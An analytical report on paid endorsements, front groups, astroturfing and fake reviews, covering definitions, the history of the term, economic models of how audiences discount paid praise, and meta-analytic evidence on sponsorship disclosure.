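# Why paid endorsements and astroturfing lose credibility, and when they do not

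## Paid endorsements, front groups and astroturfing: definitions and the argument

An endorsement is a statement in favour of a product, a policy or a party, made by someone the audience takes to be independent of it. Sellers and campaigners pay for such statements because people tend to give more weight to a customer, a doctor or a neighbour than to a company praising its own goods. If the statement carries weight because the speaker seems independent, then audiences who learn that the speaker was paid should give it less weight. A stronger claim is that paying for influence backfires because audiences find out and stop listening, which leaves the buyer worse off than before. Whether this happens depends on several things that are easily confused, so this section starts by defining the terms.

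### The kinds of bought support

The Federal Trade Commission's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), which set out how the US consumer-protection agency interprets advertising law, define an endorsement as any promotional message that consumers are likely to believe reflects the views or experience of someone other than the advertiser. A well-known actor who calls a home gym the best he has tried is an endorser even if he is reading from a script, while an unknown announcer who praises a painkiller on the drug company's behalf is not. A message counts as an endorsement even if the speaker sincerely holds exactly the same view as the advertiser. The Commission's definition covers only the promotion of products, services, companies and industries, but this report uses the word more broadly because letters to a senator raise the same problem.

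Sponsored content is material that someone pays to have made or placed in a medium that otherwise carries unpaid material, such as an article that a bank pays a newspaper to run. The trade calls it native advertising when the publisher makes it look like the news around it. The Commission said in its *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* that online publishers can do this easily and cheaply.

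An incentivised review comes from a real customer who received money, a refund or a free product for writing it. Business Companion, a guidance site for British traders, also counts discounts as incentives. The UK's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* defines a fake consumer review as one that claims to be based on a person's genuine experience but is not, and it lists reviews that conceal an incentive separately. People often use "fake review" for both, and the term covers both here because each gives the reader a false idea of where the opinion came from.

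A front group is an organisation that presents itself as independent while a concealed sponsor funds and directs it. The Commission gives the hypothetical example of a trampoline maker that runs a review website posing as an independent trampoline institute. Astroturfing presents a sponsored campaign as spontaneous support from many independent citizens or customers, rather than from one respectable organisation. A campaign can use both.

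Most of these cases differ in whether the audience can see the payment and whether the speaker is real, meaning that the person or group exists, is who they appear to be, and holds the opinion.

| | Real speaker | Invented speaker or impostor |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible payment** | A film star in a television commercial; a review whose writer mentions the free sample | Actors playing shoppers in an obvious dramatisation |
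| **Hidden payment** | A customer who keeps quiet about a refund; citizens who support a front group without knowing who runs it | Reviews from made-up accounts; letters in the names of people who never saw them |

Astroturfing can fall in either of the bottom two cells, which is one reason why people disagree about what deserves the name.

### Four hard cases

Whether an advertiser must disclose a benefit to an endorser depends on what the endorser expected when speaking. The Commission gives the example of restaurant diners who are secretly filmed giving their opinion of a new burger and learn only afterwards that they will be paid for the footage. The advertiser need not disclose the payment. If a sign on the door had told the diners about the filming, the advertiser would have to say so, because the hope of appearing on television might have improved their opinion of the burger. The same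 reasoning applies to a woman who has praised a brand of dog food for years before the manufacturer starts paying her. Her old posts are still unpaid opinions, but her new ones are paid endorsements, even if she would have written the same words anyway, because her readers have no way to check whether she would have.

A real citizens' group with one large donor is harder to classify. By the definition above, it is a front group only if the donor also directs it. But direction comes in degrees, and a group that depends on one donor may avoid certain positions without being told to. The Commission holds that if a drug company pays a substantial share of the cost of a study, advertisements that cite the findings should mention who paid, even when an outside organisation designs and runs the study. Some scholars go further and treat any unreported funding of a citizens' movement by a business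 or political group as astroturfing. It seems more useful to say that a group that hides its donor is making an undisclosed paid endorsement, and becomes a front group when the donor begins to decide what it says.

The third case is a consultant who recruits people who already agree. A developer hires her, and she finds two hundred residents who want the new stadium and helps each of them write to the council. Every letter is honest, but the number of letters may mislead the council. The Los Angeles Times, in *Synthetic opinion* (2007), observed that a member of Congress will take notice of a thousand letters on a bill, or even a hundred. Presumably this is because each person who takes the trouble to write stands for many others who agree but did not bother. That inference fails when a consultant has found the writers and helped them write, and two hundred letters may then be nearly all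 the support there is. The Christian Science Monitor, in *The time-honored practice of Astroturf lobbying*, counted it as astroturfing when a lobbyist drafts an angry letter and gets a compliant local to place it in the hometown paper. Campaigners who work this way reply that every movement needs organisers, and they have a point. By definition, the consultant's work is ordinary lobbying if the residents' letters name the developer's campaign, and astroturfing if they pass for unprompted ones.

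The last case is a real person who signs a letter written by software. The Commission lets advertisers reword an endorser's view if they do not distort it. In the UK Act, "writing" a review includes creating it by any means, and the test for a fake is whether the review is based on real experience. Under both approaches, who or what chose the words is not decisive. The situation is not entirely new. The Christian Science Monitor's *Faking the voice of the people* described a Republican National Committee form letter praising President Bush that nearly 75 newspapers printed, often verbatim. A person who reads a machine-written letter, agrees with it and signs it is a real speaker. But if the software added a made-up job loss or sick relative to make the letter more moving, there is no real speaker behind that part. If a sponsor supplied the software, the question of whether payment is visible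 remains open, whether or not the speaker is real.

### The word "astroturf" and how scholars use it

AstroTurf is a brand of artificial grass named after the Astrodome, the Houston stadium that installed it in 1966. The political term plays on "grassroots" and is usually credited to Lloyd Bentsen, a Democratic senator from Texas. *Astroturf* (2021), on the etymology site Word Histories, reproduced the Washington Post report of 7 August 1985 that quoted him. The insurance lobby had spent more than $5 million and generated 1.6 million pieces of mail to lawmakers in a campaign against proposals to tax employees' fringe benefits and the growth in value of life insurance policies. Bentsen dismissed the cards and letters he received as "generated mail" and said, "A fellow from Texas can tell the difference between grass roots and Astro Turf." Time's *Peddling Influence* put the insurers' direct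 mail at 7 million preprinted, postage-paid cards and called the campaign successful by the time the bill had passed the House.

Bentsen probably popularized the joke but did not invent it. Word Histories also cites the essayist Sam Smith, who compared the fashionable populists among the Democrats of 1972 to salesmen hawking Astroturf, and a Nebraska newspaper that made the same comparison in 1976. The form "astroturfing" came later, and the earliest example in Barry Popik's *Astroturf (Astroturfing)* is from 1993. The practice is much older than the term. Ryan Sager (2011) pointed to Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, where Cassius forges letters from several citizens to win Brutus over to the assassination.

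Alloing, Fournier and colleagues (2026), in the review *Inauthentic Authenticity* in the *International Journal of Communication*, recount a version in which Bentsen's letters concerned a tax on alcohol, though they express some doubt about its accuracy. The contemporary report is clear that the subject was insurance. Later retellings seem to have merged the insurance letters with a second episode. In a mailing-list post, *Astroturf*, the lexicographer Grant Barrett (2004) places the 1985 quotation beside one from April 1986, when Bentsen used the same figure of speech about newspaper coupons from the Distilled Spirits Council, a trade body opposed to higher liquor taxes. Senders had altered a third of the 190 coupons that reached his office so that they supported the tax.

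The slip about alcohol does not affect the review's main task, which was to find out what researchers mean by astroturfing. Alloing and colleagues searched Google Scholar for publications from January 1986 to June 2022 and kept 2,120 journal articles and conference papers that mentioned the term in the title, abstract or keywords. They then examined the definitions in the 41 that had it in the title and dealt only with astroturfing. They found no stable consensus. Some researchers define astroturfing by deception and others by central coordination, although genuine movements coordinate too. One group confines digital astroturfing to political actors, while others include fake product comments. Several treat astroturfing as a synonym for disinformation, which Alloing and colleagues reject because an astroturf campaign can spread accurate information. The only point of agreement was the intention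 to make grassroots support look larger than it is.

This fits the consultant's case above fairly well, where each letter was true but the total was misleading. The count of 41 is only a rough guide, however, because a search for one word will miss research on front groups or bought reviews that uses other terms.

Alloing and colleagues then proposed their own grid. One axis is the sponsor's sincerity, meaning whether it acts openly, and the other is the public's authenticity. They found that a public relations agency working for bottle makers was behind Friends of Glass, a "movement" of European citizens. On their grid, it has an insincere sponsor and an authentic public. The grid resembles the table above, but they class people who take payment as an inauthentic public, alongside false accounts. This groups a paid customer who means what she says with a customer who does not exist, though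 audiences may well respond to the two differently.

### Disclosure, detection and exposure

"The audience finds out" can describe different events. One is disclosure, in which the buyer, the endorser or the platform states that someone paid. Disclosure normally arrives with the message, so readers can take the payment into account before forming an opinion. It can also go unread, as in the Commission's example of an influencer who names her sponsor only on her profile page, where people looking at her posts could easily miss it.

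Detection occurs when someone outside the campaign, such as a platform's fraud team, a journalist or a rival firm, discovers concealed payment or coordination. Exposure occurs when the audience learns of the concealed sponsorship after the campaign has begun. Detection need not lead to exposure. A shopping site that quietly deletes two hundred bought reviews of a kettle has detected them, but people who already own the kettle may never hear of it. Bentsen was unusual in being both detector and audience. In most campaigns these are different people, and the purchase or vote that the sponsor wanted to influence can happen between detection and exposure.

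### The argument in four premises

The claim that bought influence defeats itself can now be set out as follows.

1. Audiences discount an endorsement when they know that someone paid for it.
2. Audiences do find out about the payment.
3. Their finding out costs the buyer more than the endorsement had gained.
4. Larger campaigns make all of this worse for the buyer.

People discount a message when they give it less weight because of what they know about its source's motive. Psychologists and marketing researchers connect this with persuasion knowledge, which is people's beliefs about how and why others try to persuade them. The first premise requires the discount to be large enough to matter. A reader who trusts a labelled review slightly less than an unlabelled one may still buy the product.

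The second premise covers both disclosure and exposure. It matters most for naive audiences, who take messages at face value until somebody tells them otherwise. Aware audiences allow for the chance that any given message is paid for, so they may discount every message a little without learning of a particular payment. Some of that discount then falls on honest speakers.

The argument depends most on the third premise, which is stricter than it looks. If a campaign gains the buyer an amount *g*, exposure would cost the buyer *c*, and the chance of exposure is *p*, then a buyer who keeps the gain either way makes *g* − *pc* on average. This is negative only when *c* is greater than *g*/*p*. If exposure is certain, the cost need only exceed the gain, but if one campaign in ten is exposed, the cost must be more than ten times the gain. The second and third premises therefore depend partly on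 each other. Only costs to the buyer count. When the exposure of one dishonest firm makes people distrust honest firms of the same kind, an effect known as spillover, that harm gives the buyer no reason to stop.

The fourth premise extends the argument to larger campaigns. They leave more traces and involve more people who might talk, so *p* may rise, and exposure may cause a bigger scandal. But *g* presumably rises too, so the premise holds only if the expected loss grows faster than the gain.

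The sections that follow test the premises in this order, beginning with why knowledge of a payment should weaken an endorsement at all.

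## Why knowing about the payment weakens an endorsement

A favourable review is evidence that a product is good only if good products attract more favourable reviews than bad ones. Suppose an honest reviewer praises a good product 90% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time, because tastes differ and some people are easily pleased. Praise is then three times as likely for a good product as for a bad one, and statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, a reader multiplies her earlier odds by this ratio. If she thought the product was equally likely to be good or bad, her odds that it is good rise from 1:1 to 3:1, which is a probability of 75%.

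Now suppose that sellers pay half of the reviewers, who then praise everything, and that the reader knows this but cannot tell which reviewers are paid. A good product now gets praise 95% of the time, from all of the paid reviewers and nine in ten of the honest ones, while a bad product gets it 65% of the time. The likelihood ratio drops from 3 to 0.95/0.65, or about 1.46, so a positive review raises the reader's estimate that the product is good from 50% to only 59%. If sellers pay every reviewer, good and bad products get the same praise, the ratio is 1, and the reader learns nothing from it. Criticism remains just as informative as long as some reviewers are honest, because paid reviewers never criticize. With half of the reviewers paid, one critical review lowers the reader's estimate from 50% to 12.5%, the same as if all of them were honest.

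As with the dog-food customer, the discount applies whether or not the payment changed anyone's mind. This arithmetic supports the argument's first premise but not its third. A reader who learns that a seller bought a particular review goes back to 50%, where she started. The seller has wasted the fee, but she thinks no less of the product than if nobody had reviewed it. For her to think less of it than before, the payment itself has to be evidence against the product, as it would be if sellers of bad products were more likely to pay. If 80% of them buy reviews and only 20% of the sellers of good products do, then learning of a purchase moves the reader from 50% to 20%. If the two percentages are swapped, the same discovery moves her up to 80%, which is roughly what defenders of expensive advertising have in mind.

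### Many endorsements from one buyer

A hundred endorsements persuade more than one because their likelihood ratios multiply. Two honest favourable reviews give a ratio of 9, and five give 243. But multiplying is valid only if the reviewers are independent, meaning that only the product's quality links their verdicts. Reviewers paid by the same person are not independent. The table continues the example above and shows how strongly a reader who started at 50% should believe in the product after seeing only favourable reviews. In the middle column, each reviewer separately has an even chance of being paid by a seller. In the last column, there is an even chance that a single payer bought all the reviews, and otherwise all are honest.

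| Reviews, all favourable | All honest | Half paid, each separately | One buyer paid for all or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 59% | 59% |
| 3 | 96% | 76% | 63% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 87% | 61% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 98% | 57% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 53% |

When one buyer pays for all the reviews, the second and third add a little, but each further favourable review makes the whole set less convincing. Ten honest reviewers of a good product would usually include at least one who disliked it, so unanimous praise starts to suggest that the buyer influenced the reviews. The fourth premise, that scale makes things worse, therefore has some support when the audience knows about the payment.

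Naive readers do not discount paid endorsements. A reader who mistakes five bought reviews for five honest ones becomes 99.6% confident that the product is good. The consultant's two hundred letters to the council are valuable because of the same mistake. Concealing that many endorsements have a common source is worth much more to a buyer than concealing one payment. If readers know that reviews may be bought, the buyer can make a perfect record more believable by ordering a few lukewarm reviews.

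### Cheap talk

The discussion so far has assumed that paid reviewers praise everything mechanically. Economists prefer to assume that a speaker chooses his words knowing that the audience will allow for his motives. They call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and nobody can verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the basic analysis. An informed sender reports to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. If the two want different things, the sender does not report exactly what he knows. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone, he divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reports only which interval the truth lies in.

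Suppose an adviser knows a product's quality, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer wants to act on the true quality, but the adviser wants her to act as if it were 0.1 higher. If she believed exact figures, he would add 0.1 to each, she would learn to subtract it, and he would add more. He can still be believed if he uses only two words, "low" for anything below 0.3 and "high" for anything above. The buyer then acts on the middle of the range she hears, 0.15 or 0.65. When the true quality is exactly 0.3, the adviser wants her to act on 0.4, which is equally far from both. Below 0.3 he prefers the result of saying "low", and above it the result of saying "high", so he has no reason to lie. If he wants her to overestimate by 0.25 or more, no such dividing line exists, and she does best to ignore him. Crawford and Sobel found more generally that advice is more informative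 when the two sides' preferences are closer. Those preferences are furthest apart when a reviewer earns his fee by producing a sale, whatever the product's quality.

The best theoretical case that bought influence defeats itself probably comes from the cheap-talk equilibrium. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) points out that the sender's bias is self-defeating there. The receiver corrects for it, so on average nobody is deceived, and the only effect is that less information gets through. A bank that both sells shares and publishes research on them would then want to separate the two businesses voluntarily, because investors would listen to its analysts more closely.

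The result holds only if the audience knows the speaker's bias and reasons correctly about it. Readers do not know the bias when the payment is concealed, and naive readers do not reason correctly about it even when they know.

### Fake reviews among real ones

Knapp (2026), in *Fake reviews and naive consumers*, built a model without either condition. A product has a quality *x* between 0 and 1. A consumer does not know *x*, but she reads one review, which is a number *m* on the same scale. With some probability the reviewer is real, knows the quality and reports it truthfully. Otherwise he is fake, does not know the quality and wants only to bring about a purchase. The consumer is either naive, and believes the number, or aware. An aware consumer knows what share of reviewers are fake and how they behave, and her estimate of quality is

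Pr(fake | *m*) × (average quality) + (1 − Pr(fake | *m*)) × *m*,

where Pr(fake | *m*) is the probability that a review with the number *m* is fake. A fake review contains no information about the product, so to the extent that she suspects one she falls back on the average. If the average is 0.5 and she thinks that a review of 0.9 has a 40% chance of being fake, she estimates 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.74. Knapp assumes that her best alternative is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, so the chance that she buys equals her estimate.

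A fake reviewer has to spread his scores over a range, from some threshold *c* up to 1, choosing higher scores more often than lower ones. If he always gave full marks, aware consumers would recognise them as fake and disregard them, and he could do better by writing 0.98, which they would still believe. The same reasoning rules out any other single score. As the score rises, aware consumers grow more suspicious and naive ones more enthusiastic, and in equilibrium the two effects cancel. Every fake review then produces the same average estimate among consumers, equal to *c*.

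Suppose that all qualities are equally likely, half of the reviewers are fake and half of the consumers are naive. Knapp's equations then put *c* at about 0.76. A review of 1 leads naive consumers to expect perfection and aware consumers to expect about 0.51, barely better than average. A review of 0.8 leads naive consumers to expect 0.8 and aware consumers to expect about 0.71. Either review produces an average expectation of about 0.76, compared with 0.5 without a review, so buying a fake review is worthwhile to the seller if the fee is low. Knapp concludes that moderate reviews may be fake too, and that a good fake may mention a minor flaw.

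Knapp also considers products with several reviewers. If the fake reviewers can coordinate by observing the product's quality, there is an equilibrium in which the worst products get the most positive fake reviews, and every set of fake reviews has the same effect on consumers. As with the single buyer in the table, more coordinated endorsements need not persuade aware readers any further.

### What more awareness does

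The fake reviewer writes for both naive and aware consumers, so a campaign that makes some naive consumers aware changes what he writes. If half of the reviewers are fake, the same equations give an average estimate after a fake review of about 0.88 when three quarters of consumers are naive, 0.76 when half are, 0.66 when a quarter are and 0.59 when none are. The effect of a fake review shrinks steadily as more consumers become aware, but it does not reach zero even when all of them are, because they know that half of the reviews are fake but not which ones.

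Consumers who become aware of fake reviews make better decisions. Those who stay naive also gain, because the fakes they see are less extreme. Consumers who were already aware lose, because fake reviews now overlap with a wider range of real ones, which makes it harder to judge how much to trust a good review. Knapp proves that the total effect on consumers is positive when nearly all or nearly none of them are naive, and numerical results for the cases in between are generally positive too. In *Misinformation and Mistrust*, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025) also distinguish the harm of being misled by fakes from the harm of distrusting honest reviews, using a model of Amazon.

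It is not obvious who would run such a campaign. Aware consumers would be worse off, platforms earn money from sales, and an honest seller who accuses its competitors of buying reviews is hard to believe. Knapp takes this as a reason for governments to run one.

Knapp then lets the real reviewers think strategically, and finds that a reviewer who cares only about helping consumers will not always tell the truth. Suppose the product in the half-and-half example deserves 0.95. If the reviewer writes 0.95, aware readers discount it to about 0.56, and many of them pass over an excellent product. If he writes 0.76, both groups believe him. Naive readers now underestimate the product a little, but aware readers underestimate it much less. The loss from a wrong decision grows with the square of the error, so the expected loss to consumers as a whole falls by half. In equilibrium, such a reviewer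 is truthful about products below the threshold and gives every better product the threshold score.

The fake reviewers then tone down their praise to match his, which protects naive readers. If all real reviewers behave like this, the outcome can be the same as if every consumer were aware, but only when fakes and naive readers are fairly rare. By Knapp's formula for the case where all qualities are equally likely, the result holds only if fewer than about 17% of consumers are naive when half of the reviewers are fake, or fewer than about 52% when a tenth are fake. It also assumes that people who write reviews to be helpful can work out how much to understate, which seems doubtful, though many of them may well sense that a review without a single complaint looks bought. In either version, honest sellers of excellent products bear part of the harm, since nobody can credibly say how good those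 products are, and the people who buy fake reviews don't compensate them for it.

### When the audience knows the bias

Kartik and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about awareness. In their model the sender is always biased, and aware receivers know by how much. Suppose an analyst wants investors, on average, to value a share at $10 more than it is worth. If a fraction *α* of investors take his figure literally, he overstates the value by 10/*α* dollars, which is $20 if half are naive and $100 if a tenth are. Aware investors know his rule, so they subtract the excess and arrive at the true value. The average valuation is exactly $10 too high whatever the naive fraction, so he has no reason to exaggerate further.

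A campaign that makes more investors aware therefore does not help those who were already aware, and it leads those who remain naive to make larger errors. It does not hurt the analyst either, because he gets the result he wanted as long as a few people believe him.

This result does not describe paid endorsements well, so it does not show that the buyer loses nothing when the first two premises hold for most of the audience. It relies on the sender being able to make claims without an upper limit, whereas a star rating stops at five, and on naive people believing any figure, however wild. Kartik and colleagues note that with an upper limit the sender reveals the truth only up to a certain point. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006) studied that version, which approaches the unlimited one as the range of possible facts grows.

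Knapp's model predicts milder claims as awareness rises, and he cites some evidence for this. In an experiment on credit ratings, participants with a conflict of interest gave much less biased ratings when the investors were more sophisticated. Actual credit ratings were also more inflated during the boom before 2007, which presumably attracted inexperienced investors, than afterwards. The experiment seems to be the better evidence, since a boom changes many other things at once. Knapp's assumptions are also more natural for concealed payments, because the reader does not know which speakers are paid. The Kartik model is closer to a labelled advertisement or a salesman's pitch.

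Another version of the Kartik model suggests why buyers might keep buying influence even when it deceives nobody. In this version, every receiver is aware of the sender's motive, and lying harms the sender in some way, such as through a legal penalty, the expense of fabricating evidence or a bad conscience. The sender exaggerates anyway, and the receivers discount the exaggeration, so he suffers the harm without deceiving anyone. He would be better off if he could commit to honesty. But receivers who expect exaggeration would discount an honest statement too, so any sender who stopped first would be worse off.

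### Learning in spite of fakes

Readers usually see many reviews, and over time they may be able to work out the truth despite the fakes. Glazer, Herrera and Perry (2021), in *Fake Reviews*, found that they can. In their model a product is either good or bad, and reviews arrive one after another. An honest reviewer reports his impression, a number between 0 and 1 that tends to be higher for good products. A fake one sends whatever raises the readers' belief most. There are no naive readers. After a review *m*, a reader multiplies her odds that the product is good by

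(*Q* × *t*₁(*m*) + *f*(*m*)) / (*Q* × *t*₀(*m*) + *f*(*m*)),

where *Q* is the odds that a reviewer is honest, *t*₁ and *t*₀ measure how often honest reviewers send *m* about good and bad products, and *f* measures how often fake reviewers send it. The fakes add the same amount above and below the line, which pulls the ratio towards 1. With the figures from the beginning of this chapter of the argument, *Q* is 1 and the expression becomes (0.9 + 1)/(0.3 + 1), which is 1.46 again. Glazer and colleagues remark that if reviewers can only give a "like" or withhold it, fake ones simply always give it, as they did there.

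On the finer scale, fake reviewers blend in much as they do in Knapp's model. In one example, three quarters of reviewers are honest, and the fakes send only numbers above two thirds. No single review can then raise a reader's belief that the product is good from 50% to more than 67%. Lower reviews come only from honest reviewers and stay as informative as they would be without fakes, so each review still, on average, raises belief in good products and lowers it in bad ones.

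Glazer and colleagues also concluded that when a platform deletes or merges suspicious reviews, it can only do harm, since fake reviewers would adapt. That holds for a platform that can see only the reviews, but real platforms also see accounts, payments and purchase records.

The learning can be very slow. In the 90%-and-30% example, a reader needs about three times as many reviews to become equally sure of a good product when half of the reviewers are paid, and about nineteen times as many when nine in ten are. It also depends on readers knowing the share of fakes, which Glazer and colleagues assume. Readers who believe that half of the reviewers are paid, when nine in ten are, grow more confident in a bad product as reviews accumulate. The product gets praise 93% of the time. These readers multiply their odds that it is good by 1.46 for each favourable review and divide them by 7 for each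 critical one, but critical reviews are too rare to offset the praise. This happens even though the readers are suspicious and reason correctly from what they believe. Glazer and colleagues suggest extending the model to let readers learn the share of fakes, and expect that long-term senders would then also try to persuade readers that fakes are rare.

### How people come to discount

Few people do these calculations, but psychologists have described habits of thought that have a similar effect. One comes from attribution theory, the study of how people explain behaviour. In the early 1970s, the social psychologist Harold Kelley proposed the discounting principle, which holds that people give less weight to one possible cause of an action when they can see another plausible cause. If an actor praises a watch, viewers may suppose that he likes it, but they become less sure when they know he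 was paid, because the fee would explain the praise just as well. Kelley also described the reverse case, in which someone acts despite a reason not to. A paid spokesman who admits a fault in his sponsor's product is unusually believable because his fee gave him a reason to keep quiet.

The other account is about what people learn from a lifetime of sales pitches. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) criticized theories of persuasion for ignoring what its targets know about it. In the model, people gradually build up persuasion knowledge and use it to cope with each new attempt. According to the teaching notes *Persuasion and attitude change*, this knowledge includes beliefs about whether a tactic works and whether it is appropriate. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) reviewed the model's extensive influence on research in consumer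 psychology and advertising.

People also use persuasion knowledge to revise their attitude to the marketer, which the arithmetic of likelihood ratios leaves out. A customer who finds a hidden payment underhand may end up liking the company less than if it had said nothing, even if she learns nothing new about the product. This is one way exposure could cause the loss that the third premise requires. But she may also decide that the tactic is acceptable, since everyone knows that film stars are paid to advertise coffee.

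People also have to think of using what they know. According to the same notes, Campbell and Kirmani (2000) held that whether people infer a persuader's motive depends on how readily that motive comes to mind and how much mental capacity they have to spare. The economists' division of readers into naive and aware is therefore too simple. A shopper who knows that companies buy reviews may not think of it during the thirty seconds she spends choosing a phone charger. Experiments are needed to measure how much people actually discount endorsements.

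### When payment is informative

Economists have argued since the 1970s that payment can also be a reason to listen more. Phillip Nelson (1974) observed that many advertisements contain almost no information, and suggested that buyers learn from the fact that the company spent money on them. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts (1986) formalized the idea in a model where advertising signals quality mainly because good products win repeat purchases.

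Suppose that launching a drink with a famous singer costs $10 million and brings in $6 million from people who try it once. If the drink is good, they come back and bring in another $8 million in profit, so the company gains $4 million overall. If it is bad, nobody returns and the company loses $4 million. Only a company with a good drink would then hire the singer, so customers who understand this can infer quality from her appearance alone, even if she has never tasted the drink. Learning that she was paid therefore raises their belief that it is good. Hiring an unknown actor to read the same script would cost less, so it would be weaker evidence of quality.

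The argument holds only if customers can see roughly how much the company spent, discover the quality after buying, and have the chance to buy again. A hidden payment fails the first condition because customers don't know about it. A $5 review would not reassure them even if the company disclosed the payment, because a seller of bad products can afford it too. Political campaigns often fail the last two conditions, since the public may never find out whether the promised effects came about and a legislature may vote on a bill only once.

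Even for ordinary products, the evidence on whether advertising signals quality is inconclusive (Lai and Ng, 2023). Lai and Ng extended the Milgrom and Roberts model to include the possibility that a firm goes out of business before its customers can return. This possibility has two opposing effects on the amount of advertising, which may rise or fall depending on which effect is stronger.

Arguably, a better defence of paid endorsements is that the endorser has a reputation to lose. A reviewer of camping equipment who lives off her audience may accept a $5,000 fee to praise a good tent and refuse the same fee for a bad one. If praising a bad tent carries an even chance of losing her $20,000 in future income, the expected loss is twice the fee. Her paid praise may be less informative than an honest stranger's, but it is still informative. If she would praise 95% of good tents and 50% of bad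 ones, the likelihood ratio is 1.9, and a reader who gave the tent a 50% chance of being good should raise that to 66%. This works only if the audience can recognise her from one review to the next and find out when she was wrong. Reviews from throwaway accounts meet neither condition.

Reputation does not make people entirely honest, though. Knapp cites a model by Stephen Morris (2001) in which an unbiased adviser sometimes gives advice he does not believe, because honest advice would make him look bought and nobody would listen to him next time. Glazer and colleagues mention the opposite danger in their conclusion, that a fake source that readers can recognise may occasionally publish true articles to conceal its purpose.

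## How much audiences discount when payment is disclosed

In most experiments on disclosure, researchers show two groups the same article, video or blog post, tell only one group that a company paid for it, and compare what the groups think of the message and the brand. Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content*, combined 473 such results from 61 papers and 57 data sets, with about 279,000 participants. The material included product placement in films, advertorials, branded games and paid mentions in blogs.

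Each result is a correlation, which is negative if disclosure lowers a rating and positive if it raises one. The average for credibility was −0.132, a small effect. If equal numbers of people did and did not see a disclosure, those who saw it rated credibility about 0.27 standard deviations lower. The standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary, is often a little over one point on a seven-point scale, so disclosure lowers the rating by roughly a third of a point. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who saw no disclosure would give the higher rating about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if disclosure had no effect.

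The table shows the averages that bear most directly on the first premise. The third column converts each correlation in the same way.

| Response | Average correlation | Difference in standard deviations | Significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the content as advertising | 0.255 | 0.53 | Yes |
| Understanding that it is meant to persuade | 0.257 | 0.53 | Yes |
| Resistance, such as scepticism or feeling deceived | 0.110 | 0.22 | Yes |
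| Credibility of the message or source | −0.132 | −0.27 | Yes |
| Attitude to the brand | −0.108 | −0.22 | Yes |
| Overall opinion of the source or platform | −0.054 | −0.11 | No |
| Intention to buy or otherwise favour the brand | −0.023 | −0.05 | No |

Eisend and colleagues say in their abstract that disclosure reduces people's overall opinion of the source. But in the text they claim significance only at the weaker 10% level, and their results table does not mark it as significant at all, so it is safer to treat this effect as unproven.

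Disclosure has about twice as large an effect on what people know as on what they feel, and it hardly changes what they intend to do. The result on intentions matters most to someone buying an endorsement. It comes from 19 data sets with more than 137,000 participants, so small samples are unlikely to explain it. Intentions are an imperfect guide to purchases, but if anything, people probably exaggerate their resistance when a questionnaire has just pointed out the sponsor.

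In the earlier Bayesian example, a reader who learned that a seller had bought a review returned to her original belief. These experiments do not directly measure whether audiences do the same, because they compare disclosed messages with undisclosed ones rather than with no message. But if an endorsement had improved attitudes to a brand by half a standard deviation, losing 0.22 standard deviations to disclosure would still leave more than half of the gain.

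Disclosure may also benefit the buyer. Eisend and colleagues found that people who recognised content as advertising remembered the brand better but did not like it less. Attitudes toward the brand fell among people who understood that someone was trying to persuade them. A company that mainly needs to become known may therefore accept a label, and Eisend and colleagues recommend sponsored content mainly for new brands.

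### Timing and wording

The effect of disclosure depends heavily on when people learn of the payment. Disclosures that came after the sponsored content had an average correlation of −0.423 with credibility, equivalent to a difference of more than 0.9 standard deviations, while the average for all other disclosures was −0.014. For attitude to the brand, the average was −0.348 for disclosures after the content and −0.048 for the others. Disclosures shown during the content did no visible harm to credibility or brand attitude. The overall averages are modest because they combine the large effect of later disclosures with the near-zero effect of the others.

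One explanation, from Friestad and Wright's persuasion knowledge model, is that people reinterpret what they have seen once they realise it was meant to persuade them. A viewer who enjoys a cooking video and then learns that the maker of the frying pan paid for it has to revise her opinion, and she may feel tricked. Late disclosure therefore resembles the exposure of a hidden payment more than a label at the top of the page does, although experimenters tell everyone within minutes, which rarely happens outside a laboratory. The evidence is also limited. Only 15 of the 82 estimates for credibility involved late disclosure, and Eisend and colleagues tested each feature separately, so those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways. Even with late disclosure, the fall in intentions was small (−0.072) and not significant.

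The wording of a disclosure affects understanding more than trust. Disclosures that contained the word "advertising" had a correlation of 0.418 with recognition, compared with 0.204 for others. Their correlation with credibility was 0.008, compared with −0.150 for other wordings, though this result rests on only six estimates. If it holds up, it undermines the usual commercial reason for preferring vaguer phrases, which is that blunt wording damages credibility.

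The discount was larger for some audiences and products. Credibility fell more in American samples (−0.232) than elsewhere (−0.031), and more for products that people buy without much thought (−0.301) than for those they consider carefully (−0.036). Disclosure barely improved children's and adolescents' recognition of advertising. The effect on attitude to the brand averaged −0.108 and weakened by 0.044 a year. Later experiments may have used different material, but the trend suggests that people were getting used to disclosed sponsorship rather than turning against it.

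### Labels that readers miss

A disclosure can work only if people notice and understand it, and most readers of native advertising do not. The University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize* summarises two experiments by Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans. In the first, 242 people each read an ordinary news story and an advertisement that looked like one and quoted an executive of a fictitious company. The researchers varied the label's wording and position across twelve versions of the advertisement. Only 17 people, or 7%, identified it as advertising. They were seven times more likely to do so if the label said "advertising" or "sponsored content" than if it used phrases such as "brand voice" or "presented by".

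In their second experiment, Wojdynski and Evans tracked readers' eyes. When the label was at the top of the page, where the Federal Trade Commission had recommended putting it, 40% of readers looked at it, compared with 90% when it was in the middle and 60% when it was at the bottom. If each position had about the same number of readers, more than 60% looked at the label overall. Only 17% identified the article as an advertisement, so most of those who looked at the label must have missed its meaning or ignored it.

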